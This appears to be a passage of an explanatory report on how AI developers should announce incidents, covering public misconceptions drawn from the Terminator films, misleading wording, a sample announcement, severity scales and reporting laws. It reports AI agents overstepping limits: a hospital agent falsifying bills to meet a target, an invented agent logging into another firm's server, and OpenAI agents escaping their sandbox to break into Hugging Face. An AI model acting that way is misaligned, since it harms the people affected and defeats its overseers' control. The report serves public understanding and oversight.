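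No briefing can control how a video clip is used months later. Officials who discuss these tests in public should assume that people will hear only one sentence of their answer, and should say in that sentence that the scenario was invented. When asked whether Claude was ready to kill someone, McGregor could have answered, "In an invented scenario, yes."

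## What should the statement say, and should it mention the films?

A statement about an AI incident should give people the information they need and don't already have. Engineers can't easily guess what that is, so somebody has to ask the audience. The evidence favours leaving the films out of the first statement and answering honestly when someone brings them up. An unprompted denial from a company under suspicion does little good and may occasionally do harm.

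### Finding out what people already believe

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something happens. Someone who thinks cold weather causes colds, for example, will put on a scarf rather than wash their hands. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) describes a way of writing about risk that starts from such ideas. Morgan and his colleagues complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft to their staff for approval. Both groups may know little about what readers believe or have to decide. When the message fails, its writers may blame the readers for being stupid or hysterical.

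Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, which Fischhoff co-wrote, sets out five steps. In the hospital case, they might look like this:

1. Ask patients what they are trying to decide, such as whether to pay a bill, and ask experts what they know that bears on it.
2. Draw the experts' knowledge as a diagram of causes and effects, running from the open connection to the false charge to the debt collector's letter.
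3. Interview patients with open questions, so that they explain the subject in their own words.
4. Compare the interviews with the diagram and look for gaps in both.
5. Write a message that fills the gaps, then ask patients to say aloud whatever comes into their heads as they read it.

The interviews often turn up beliefs that experts would not have thought to address. When researchers asked people about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, many assumed that it would contaminate a home for years, as toxic waste does, when in fact it is easy to deal with. A leaflet full of radiation measurements would not have corrected that mistake. Someone who hears that an AI agent "escaped" might similarly assume that it is loose for good, and would need to know whether the company has stopped it.

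Sometimes it is the experts who lack information. In Kenya, food safety specialists did not understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses. The specialists did not know that shoppers were afraid of the chemical.

*Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)* cites a recommendation to interview a varied group of about 10 to 15 people, so this work does not require a large survey. But nobody can do even that in the first hours of an emergency, so a developer would have to run the interviews beforehand, using an invented incident. The method works best when readers have a decision to make, as a patient with a false bill does. Most people who see the news can do very little about it, so for them the interviews would mainly show which misunderstandings to prevent.

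### What a film viewer may get right and wrong

Without such interviews, the plots of the films are a rough guide to what people may assume. Someone who knows *The Terminator* and hears that the hospital agent changed real patients' bills may think that the agent hates people, that it is conscious, or that every copy of it is part of one mind.

Skynet does not express hatred for people in The Terminator. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug points out that a character in the first film says Skynet acted because it "saw all people as a threat". In the sequel, it fights back when its operators try to switch it off. Yet when a podcast host asked the journalist Kelsey Piper about the film in 2021, she talked of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". If someone who writes about AI risk remembers such films that way, many other viewers probably do too.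 The developer can supply the missing motive by explaining that the agent was trying to reach a billing target.

Morris notes that scientists and philosophers generally do not accept claims that current AI is conscious, but that no current method can settle whether a machine is. A company would therefore overstate what is known if it announced that its agent certainly has no inner life. It has no need to raise the subject, since a patient with a false bill has the same problem whether or not the agent is conscious.

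The statement should identify which systems took part, so that other hospitals using the agent know whether to check their own records. In the Hugging Face break-in, some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack and others refused. In the Terminator films, one mind, Skynet, controls all the machines, so a viewer may assume that every hospital using the agent is affected.

The film's viewers are right that a machine can pursue a goal past the limits people have set for it. Many others don't know this, including the roughly four in ten Americans in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey who thought generative AI only follows orders. One sentence can help both groups: "We told the agent not to change billing records, and it changed them to reach a target we had set." The film's viewers learn that the agent had an ordinary motive, and everyone else learns that no employee ordered the changes.

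### Does repeating a myth strengthen it?

Many people who warn about AI would rather nobody mentioned *The Terminator*. Piper said comparisons with science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who hear about killer robots and time travellers find the whole subject ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained in 2018 about journalists who illustrate every article with a picture from the film.

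Psychologists once seemed to have another reason for companies not to mention the films. People tend to believe claims that feel familiar, so a company that says "This is not Skynet" might strengthen the association it wants to break. Researchers call this the familiarity backfire effect.

The best-known evidence that repeating a myth can backfire is an experiment by Ian Skurnik and colleagues with a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour later, readers misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they thought worse of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. However, as *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* points out, the study is hard to evaluate because the researchers never published it. When another team later tried the same flyer and tested people after a week, it had reduced misconceptions more than a version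 that left the myths out.

In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) ran three experiments with 1,718 people, using false claims that hardly anyone had heard before, because corrections seemed most likely to spread misinformation there. Results varied somewhat, but overall, people who had seen only the correction did not hold stronger misconceptions a week later than people who had seen nothing. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, also failed to reproduce a backfire effect that an earlier study had found with vaccine myths.

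A company's denial differs from a fact-check because the company has an interest in being believed. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested denials of claims that nobody had made. In one invented news report, a football club drops its star player, and the chairman says that this was not because of a failed drug test. In their first two experiments, such denials did not make people more suspicious, but after a week they did not make people less suspicious either.

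The third experiment included sources that readers had reason to doubt, such as a city spokesperson who denied that a new stadium had caused a budget deficit. When people rated possible causes on a scale, the denial made no difference. When they explained the deficit in their own words, the denial made them more likely to blame the stadium. One participant reasoned that the city had denied it, "so it is probably due to the sports arena".

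A developer that says "This is not Skynet" before anyone has asked is in much the same position as that spokesperson. The evidence of harm is mixed, and Prike and colleagues still recommend corrections in general. But the developer has little to gain from a bare denial, because it gives the reader no other explanation of what happened.

### Correcting the comparison

A developer could instead name the film and explain where the comparison fails. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that corrections generally help, whatever their tone or position on the page, and work best when they give a detailed reason. By this standard, "This is not Skynet" is a poor correction because it gives no reason. The developer could do better, without needing to mention the film, by saying "The agent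 changed the bills to reach a target, and we have cut off its access."

*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, cites less encouraging evidence. In one meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, corrections of misinformation about science had no significant effect overall. In another, false beliefs persisted more strongly when the correction was more detailed, which contradicts the psychologists' advice. The disagreement may be partly due to the kinds of belief involved. Somebody who has argued about climate change for years has a reason to resist a correction, but somebody who heard about a billing agent an hour ago probably doesn't.

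Inoculation, a related idea, means warning people about a misleading claim and explaining the problem with it before they meet it. Before any incident, a developer might explain how a staged test differs from a real one and why reports of either tend to come with pictures of robots. The evidence for inoculation is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raise serious doubts about the only study they know of that pools all such interventions. The psychologists' statement cites that study. Inoculation would also look bad coming from a developer, since the company would be teaching people to discount alarming news about its own products. A school or a public broadcaster would arouse less suspicion.

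Nearly all of this research is about false statements of fact, but "This is like *The Terminator*" is a comparison. It can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a company that calls the whole comparison a myth may also mislead people.

### When the comparison is partly right

skluug thinks that people who worry about AI should stop denying the resemblance. Leaving out the time travel, the film is about a machine that becomes more powerful than people and does not share their goals, which is what many of them fear. HAL 9000, too, turns on its crew because their plan to shut it down threatens the mission. A speaker who insists that the danger is nothing like the film, and then describes a machine that resists being switched off, will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. skluug suspects that many such denials come from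 a fear of sounding crazy, which is no reason to say something untrue.

This is a good argument against a flat "no", but a plain "yes" would mislead people about most real incidents. skluug is discussing a possible catastrophe, while an announcement describes something that has already happened. Like Skynet, the hospital agent broke a rule to reach a goal, but it had nothing like Skynet's power, and the incident involved forty false bills rather than the start of a war.

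The comparison with the films can also be about the people in charge. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) focuses on how nobody in government realises what the machine has become until it attacks. Its real examples include the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a graduate student released by accident. The worm stopped about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours, and no agency was watching for anything like it. A developer is unlikely to volunteer this comparison, though it suits the Hugging Face break-in rather well, since OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests go on.

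None of these experiments compared incident announcements with and without a reference to a film, so whether to include one is a matter of judgement. The first statement should probably leave it out. Space is short, many readers will not be thinking of Skynet, and a mention may put it in their minds, as may have happened in the Engagious focus groups. But journalists will ask whether the incident is like the films, and the spokesperson should have an answer ready that concedes what is true. For the hospital agent, it could be: "In one way, yes. We gave it a target, and it broke a rule to get there. It changed 40 bills. We have cut off its access, and we are checking whether it changed anything else."

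### Rogue agents and security events

A statement can suggest a film without naming one. Words such as "rogue" and "escaped" remind people of film plots, and a cautious company may use "malfunction" or "security event" instead. Both sets of words can mislead people about what happened.

| Word | What a listener may wrongly conclude | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | The system rebelled, and nobody at the company made a mistake | The rule that it broke, and who set it |
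| Escaped | It is still at large | The boundary that it crossed, and whether it is still running |
| Wanted | It has feelings or a lasting purpose of its own | The target it had, and what its records show |
| Swarm | One mind directed all of it | How many agents took part, and how they communicated |
| Malfunction | A part broke, and a repair will fix it | That the agent worked, but used a method the company had forbidden |
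| Security event | An outsider broke in, or nothing much happened | Who took what, and from whom |

Dramatic words are sometimes more accurate than mild ones. An agent that gets out of its sandbox has escaped from it, and "swarm" at least conveys that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together. "Malfunction" would describe that break-in poorly, because the agents were skilful. An engineer who hears "malfunction" will look for a fault, when the problem may be that the agent pursued its target too well.

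Critics of describing AI in human terms worry mostly that it lets the people responsible escape blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" hides the people who chose the system's data, its objectives and where it would run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that a company could blame its own failures on its "agent".

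Official language can hide the people involved just as well. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people read about a dinner guest who reached for a napkin and started a fire. Some read that "she toppled the candle", and others read of the same accident that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more of the damages. A company that writes "a security event occurred" is likewise leaving out who acted.

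### Does human-like language shift the blame?

The evidence that human-like wording about AI shifts blame is weaker than the critics suggest. Hou and colleagues used human-like and plainer versions of their neutral articles. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Readers also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings, or to people's fear of losing control over AI.

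People who read the warnings about AI's dangers later used more human-like language to describe a conversation with a chatbot. So even if a developer chooses its verbs carefully, readers might still talk about what the agent "wanted" because of what it did. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) surveyed 954 people about invented products and found that human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to choose a product, although some combinations of product and wording seemed to affect trust more.

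Petersen and Almor did find a shift in blame, but it is hard to interpret. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the company had designed the chatbot, and the advice "was generated". On a scale of 1 to 100, students rated the company's responsibility at 72 on average in the first version and 69 in the second, which is slightly contrary to the theory. But when the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for students' experience with AI, the company received less blame when the chatbot was described as acting. Only one version called the advice an error, so the two differed in more than grammar.

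Describing an AI system as human-like can also shift blame from one person to another. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI system either as an artist's tool or as an artist in its own right. When it was described as an artist, people held the human who used it less responsible and the technologist who built the underlying algorithm more responsible. A developer that tests its own agent is both builder and user, so human-like wording could increase or reduce the blame it receives. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people blame an AI system more when they see a human-like mind in it, and warned that companies might use AI as a scapegoat.

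The facts of an incident seem to matter more than how the statement phrases them. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose the method, people's average blame ratings out of 100 were 74 for the system and 50 for the user. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the system and 87 for the user. A statement that doesn't say who chose the harmful method therefore leaves out information people use to assign blame.

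Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. In both cases, people saw the developer as a major cause, but they still considered the system about as much of a cause as before. A company can therefore describe what its agent did without excusing itself, as long as it also describes what its staff did.

When the researchers described the AI system as a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done exactly the same thing. A statement that describes the system's components might similarly make the developer seem less responsible, though this experiment did not include a developer.

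Machine-like wording isn't neutral either. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people in Germany an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Wording that stressed the chatbot's precision and objectivity modestly raised trust in AI, so a writer who avoids human-like words can still push readers towards a conclusion. But "precise" is praise as well as a technical description, so the study doesn't show that "malfunction" would reassure anyone.

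### Two versions of one announcement

Suppose an invented developer, Calder, is testing an agent that plans business trips. The agent copies 400 customer records from another invented firm, Marlow Travel. A poor first statement might read:

> Calder takes security extremely seriously. During an evaluation of our most powerful agent yet, a security event occurred in which a limited number of records were accessed. The agent went rogue, escaping a highly secure environment in its determination to succeed. This is not Skynet, and there is no cause for alarm. The situation is fully contained, and we are working with our partners to strengthen the wider ecosystem.

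A better one might read:

> 4 March, 10 a.m. Yesterday, an AI agent we were testing copied 400 customer records from Marlow Travel. They contain names, email addresses and travel dates. We had told the agent to use only our test data, but it found a password and logged in to Marlow's server. We think it did this to finish its task. We had left the test connected to the internet. That was our mistake, and we are sorry. We have stopped the test, but are still checking whether the agent saved copies elsewhere. Marlow is emailing all 400 customers today. If you are one of them, be suspicious of unexpected messages about your trip, and ring Marlow before paying anyone. Our next update will be at noon tomorrow.

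The poor version uses both misleading vocabularies. "A security event occurred" leaves out everyone involved, as "the candle toppled" does, and "went rogue" blames the whole failure on the agent. In the better version, the agent copies the records and Calder leaves the connection open. Judging by Carro and Lagnado's results, readers will probably hold Calder largely responsible, so this sentence has no obvious benefit for the company. It belongs in the statement because it is true and readers need it to judge what happened.

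The statement describes the rule and the task instead of using the words "rogue" and "determination". Readers who picture a hostile machine learn that the motive was more mundane, and readers who think AI only follows orders learn that this agent did not. The statement still uses ordinary verbs, such as "found" and "copied". Hou and colleagues' results suggest that Calder would gain little from stiffer language, which would also make the statement harder to read.

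The better version drops the Skynet denial because it was unprompted, came from a company with an obvious interest, and offered no other explanation. It replaces "fully contained," which Calder does not yet know to be true, with what the company is still checking. It also cuts "our most powerful agent yet" because that was advertising.

The advice near the end follows from the mental-models method. Marlow's customers have to decide whether to trust the next email about their trip, and a thief with their travel dates could write a convincing fake. The poor version gives them nothing to act on, and they can't judge from "a limited number" how likely they are to be affected.

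Calder should still test the draft on a dozen people outside the company. Because the statement is about a travel firm, some of them will probably take "agent" to mean a travel agent, so "AI program" would be safer.

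## Would a public severity scale help?

Calder's statement would help Marlow's customers protect themselves, but other readers couldn't tell from it whether the copying of 400 travel records is a serious AI incident or a minor one. A severity scale, a fixed public ranking of events by seriousness, could help them judge. Astronomers have one for asteroids and nuclear regulators have one for accidents, but the asteroid scale depends on agreed odds and the nuclear scale on a regulator, and AI mostly lacks both. A single number would also describe the Hugging Face break-in badly, because it did little damage but was still an important warning.

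### An asteroid scare in 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass close to Earth in October 2028. His best estimate was that it would miss by about an eighth of the distance to the Moon. He thought a collision unlikely but "not entirely out of the question", and newspapers around the world ran the story. The next day astronomers found the asteroid in photographs from 1990 and worked out that it would miss by about 600,000 miles, more than twice the distance to the Moon. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects heading for Earth, opened that May and July.

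Astronomers could have ruled out a collision without the photographs. Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated from the original observations that the chance was practically zero. Marsden had gone public before others had checked the odds. He defended the announcement by saying that the publicity had made people look for old photographs, though he could presumably have asked his colleagues to look without telling the newspapers. The International Astronomical Union later offered to have experts review such predictions within 72 hours, before anyone announced them.

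Scientists who search for signals from other civilisations have a similar rule. Under principles that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 1989 and revised in 2010, anyone who detects a possible signal should have it checked before announcing it, then report it openly if it is confirmed. *The Adaptive Communication Framework (ACF) for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Discovery* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) points out that these protocols cover radio signals, and that there is no practical equivalent for a passing object that might be artificial. The checking is also hard to keep private. In December 2020 *The Guardian* reported a possible signal from the direction of the star Proxima Centauri while astronomers were still examining it. They later traced it to human radio interference.

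Waiting three days does almost no harm when an asteroid might arrive in thirty years, but a patient with a false bill needs to know today. A developer could still apply the wait to the severity rating alone, by telling patients at once and letting outsiders check the evidence before anyone publishes a rating.

### How the Torino scale works

The planetary scientist Richard Binzel proposed a scale for asteroid threats in 1995, and astronomers adopted a revised version at a meeting in Turin in 1999. The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability that an object will hit Earth with the energy it would release.

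The energy determines how far the damage would reach. An object that would release less than about 1 megaton of TNT gets a 0, because it would mostly break up in the atmosphere. From 1 to 100 megatons the destruction would be local, up to about 100,000 megatons it would be regional, and above that it would be global. The probability determines the level. An object reaches level 3 if it has at least a 1% chance of causing local destruction, and level 4 if it has the same chance of causing regional destruction. Levels 5 to 7 are for more serious threats that are still uncertain, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions.

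In 2005 Binzel and his colleagues changed the scale's wording but kept the numbers. They renamed level 1 from "events meriting careful monitoring" to "normal", after journalists had kept reporting routine discoveries as threats. They changed levels 2 to 4 from "events meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers". They also added to the descriptions of these levels that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0.

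The highest level any asteroid has reached is 4. Eldadi and colleagues describe NASA's announcement in December 2004 that the asteroid now called Apophis had a 1-in-300 chance of hitting Earth in 2029. A day later the odds had risen to about 1 in 60, and NASA added that there was a better than 98% chance that new data would rule out an impact. On 28 December, new data did rule it out. Eldadi and colleagues conclude that people can follow changing odds if someone explains them clearly. But the Indian Ocean tsunami struck on 26 December and took over the news, which weakens this evidence.

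Asteroid 2024 YR4 was a better test because far more people were paying attention. It was about 40 to 90 metres across, and astronomers estimated that an impact would release about 8 megatons of energy, enough to destroy a city. In late January 2025 the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, which raised the asteroid to level 3. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen below 0.01%, and the asteroid went back to level 0.

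Astronomers had said that the odds might well rise like this before dropping to zero. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line a million kilometres long. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line. New observations then rule out half the line. If Earth is in the half that remains, the chance of an impact doubles to 2.6%, and if it isn't, the chance falls to zero. Each result is about equally likely, so a doubling is unsurprising, though it looks like bad news. Even after several doublings, the asteroid will probably miss.

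Many headlines called the asteroid 2024 YR4 a "city killer", which fairly described its energy but left out the 97% chance that it would miss. Still, unlike in 1998, nobody had to withdraw an announcement. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the odds of impact separately and got similar peaks of 3.1% and 2.8%, so readers did not have to rely on one organisation.

### What the nuclear scale measures

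The International Nuclear Event Scale, which dates from 1990, is closer to what an AI developer would need than the Torino scale, because it rates events that have already happened rather than events that may happen. Each level on the nuclear scale represents an event roughly ten times as severe as the level below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor problem with safety equipment |
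| 2 | Incident | A significant failure of safety measures, with no actual consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

Officials rate an event separately on radiation doses and releases, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, then use the highest rating. Three Mile Island is at level 5 because its core melted, although people nearby received very small doses. The fire at Vandellòs released no radiation, but it disabled several safety systems and left so little protection that the event is rated 3. That is the highest rating possible for an event in which only the layers of protection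 failed.

Fukushima showed how badly a rating can lag behind events. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at 4 on 12 March 2011. Within days its French counterpart said it looked more like a 6. Japan raised the rating to 5 on 18 March, and to 7 on 12 April once it had better estimates of the radiation released. Most of that radiation had escaped in March, but people who saw the number jump in April could easily have thought the plant had just got much worse. The new rating also put Fukushima level with Chernobyl, though by those estimates it had released about a tenth as much radiation.

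The low early ratings at least did not determine whether Japan had to warn its neighbours. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that countries use the nuclear scale to inform the public, while their legal duty to notify others depends on whether radiation could cross a border. This separation is sensible because it lets officials correct a public rating without reopening the question of whom they should have told.

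### Scales proposed for AI

Science 2.0's *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do with It* proposes rating threats from AI the way astronomers rate the threat from asteroids. Most other proposals rate harm. MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* does not claim that scores are comparable across types, so a 3 for privacy need not be as bad as a 3 for injury. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) adds that the scores only rank events. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

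Some of these scales devote much of their range to catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, level 5 starts above a million deaths. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, from a diplomatic quarrel with small trade sanctions to nuclear war between major powers. It sets the upper limit of each level by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, 34 and 55, so the first three limits are 21, 714 and 39,270 before rounding.

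If people think of Skynet when they hear about the hospital agent, a public severity scale could show them how much less severe the incident was. But nearly every incident a developer has to announce would fall in the bottom two or three levels, so the scale would do little to distinguish between them.

### Rating the break-in at Hugging Face

Gomez and colleagues propose a series of questions instead of a single score. The answers determine whether to escalate the incident to an international response, alert other countries, or take no international action. They published the questions in April 2026, before the break-in. The table applies them to what was public by the end of July, plus later details from OpenAI about the break-in.

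| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the event? | Yes, with high confidence |
| 2 | Is this field within scope? | Yes |
| 3 | Did AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a dangerous model, or can the developer not confirm that it can stop the system? | No by late July, but arguable earlier |
| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | Yes: agents had brought down one of OpenAI's own services a week before |
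| 5a | Did it cause a recognised type of harm? | Yes: the agents took a limited amount of private data |
| 5b | Was the harm severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)? | Probably not: level 2 or 3 |
| 6 | Does containing it, or responding to its spread, take international coordination? | Not clearly |
| 7 | Did it do permanent harm with consequences in other countries? | Probably not |
| 8 | Could it easily have been severe, and could it happen elsewhere? | Yes |

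A yes at step 8 leads to an alert. That seems about right, but two of the answers could easily have been different.

The answer to step 3 depends on the date. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* puts this step before any question about harm because there may be little time to act. Only OpenAI could have answered it on 12 July, when the agents were spreading through Hugging Face's servers and nobody at the company knew. OpenAI could hardly have confirmed that it could stop an attack it hadn't noticed, so the answer that day would have been to escalate. By 21 July it had begun shutting down the tests and the attack was over.

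Step 6 depends on which events the rater knows about. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident, and Gomez and colleagues would group events up to about 90 days apart if different models show the same behaviour. If the agents' use of the German wiki is part of the same pattern, and the trouble it caused counts as harm, the incident moves from an alert to an escalation. In July, a careful outsider would have rated it an alert only because OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki.

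### Little damage, serious warning

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. The incident mattered because it was the first of its kind, which a scale of harm doesn't measure. Gomez and colleagues considered including novelty as a criterion but rejected it because they judged that novelty alone doesn't justify an international response.

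Public ratings already show the mismatch. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor, rates the event an "AI incident", the mildest of the three categories for actual harm. OpenAI called the same event a "warning shot" for the world. Both descriptions are defensible, but either one alone would badly mislead a reader.

Nuclear regulators deal with this by rating failed safeguards separately from harm, as at Vandellòs. They also collect reports of much smaller failures. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a 2024 report from an American plant that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, though nothing had leaked. An AI scale could also rate safeguards and harm separately. The break-in would then score low for harm and high for failed safeguards,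 because the agents got out of their sandbox, the monitoring of their reasoning was not running, and staff let the tests continue after an alert.

Gomez and colleagues had the same problem when they tried their questions on ten real incidents. In one, researchers needed less than three minutes to get into a database with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was rated a 2 or 3, but criminals could have raised it to a 4 or 5.

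Some harms are hard to rate on the scale. When people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, including children, the harm rated no higher than level 3 in any category. The scale's upper levels are based on countable losses, such as deaths and dollars, and do not account for who the victims are. The public would be right to be angry at a company that announced such an event as "3 out of 5".

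### No agreed odds

Astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision because they know the laws of motion and can keep measuring the orbit, but nobody can calculate the chance that the next escaped agent will do something far worse. Abraham and colleagues explain that even a good count of past incidents isn't enough, because the calculation also requires knowing how much people use the systems and how many incidents go unreported. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California makes companies that test them report both collisions and miles driven. There is no public figure for the hours AI agents run, so if break-ins doubled, the reason could just be that there were twice as many agents.

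Abraham and colleagues suggest that panels of experts should instead place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". A panel might have said in July that break-ins by unsupervised agents were rare so far and that nobody had shown how to prevent them. This is less precise than 3.1%, but experts could defend it.

A scale without odds can easily become meaningless. From 2002 to 2011 the US government rated the threat of terrorism with five colours. The level never dropped below yellow, the middle one, and people had little idea what to do differently when it rose to orange. The government eventually replaced the colours with alerts about particular threats. An AI danger level that an agency set at "elevated" and left there would probably become meaningless too.

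### Developers who rate themselves

AI developers already have their own scales, but these rate what a model can do rather than what has happened. OpenAI's scale has two levels, High and Critical, and the company has pledged to stop developing any model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models behind the break-in had reached Critical. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether they had, the company did not answer but promised a technical report.

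The definition left room for argument. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but accepted that the flaws they exploited might not have been serious enough to qualify. In a similar dispute in February, OpenAI argued that its policy did not require certain safeguards for an earlier model because that model could not work alone for long periods. Nolan noted that the models in the break-in reportedly worked alone for days. OpenAI may have had good arguments both times, but a company has an obvious reason to choose the lower level if the higher one would require it to stop work.

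Even without a formal rating, a developer can make comparisons that nobody else can check. In an update to its first post about the break-in, OpenAI said it had found no other activity at the same "level of severity or scale". This may well have been true, but readers could not tell how serious the lesser events were, and the German wiki incident turned out to be one of them.

National authorities rate nuclear accidents, which is better than leaving it to the plant's owner, though they can be slow, as at Fukushima. Japan's regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. For AI, a panel that includes outside engineers and has access to the company's logs would be a reasonable start. It would still need a way to learn about incidents the company chooses not to disclose.

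### What a rating could tell people

A scale would be most useful for comparing incidents. A reporter could explain how serious the hospital agent's false bills were by writing that they rated a 2 for harm, the same as a dozen other events that year, and would have less need to refer to *The Terminator*. A staged test could get a 0 for harm, making it hard to mistake for an attack on real patients, even in a headline.

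Patients can't learn from a rating whether their own bill is wrong or what to do about it. A rating also can't show how close the world is to losing control of AI, because nobody knows how to measure that, and a scale that ended in human extinction might give the false impression that somebody had measured it. People might also read a 2 as the second stage of an escalation, when it only describes one event.

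These are guesses so far, since the proposals for AI include little evidence of how ordinary readers would understand them. Before adopting a scale, regulators could show people the same announcement with no rating, with one number, and with separate ratings for harm and failed safeguards, then ask what they think happened and what they would do. The asteroid scale had to be reworded six years after its adoption, and a test like this might have caught the problem sooner.

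In the meantime, Calder should leave any rating out of its first statement. At ten in the morning it doesn't know whether the agent saved copies elsewhere, and a low number would have much the same effect as saying "fully contained". If an outside panel rates the incident a week later, the panel should mark the rating as provisional and explain which findings would change it, as NASA did with Apophis.

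## Who must be told, and what may be held back?

Calder can decide whether to publish a severity rating, but it may be legally required to report the incident. By December 2026 several laws required AI developers to report serious incidents. Most of these reports go to officials who don't have to publish them, and most of the laws apply only after severe harm or a serious security breach. If an agent does something strange and hurts nobody, the public will usually hear about it only if the developer discloses it or an outsider finds out.

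A developer often has good reasons to keep some details secret. Those reasons seldom justify hiding that the incident happened.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | No |
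| EU code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a breach | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
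| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Only through the office's yearly reports |
| US securities rules | A risk or a cybersecurity breach that would matter to investors | Regular filings for risks; 4 business days for a breach | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes |

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, as the European Commission (2025) points out in draft guidance. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (European Union, 2024) requires the supplier to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

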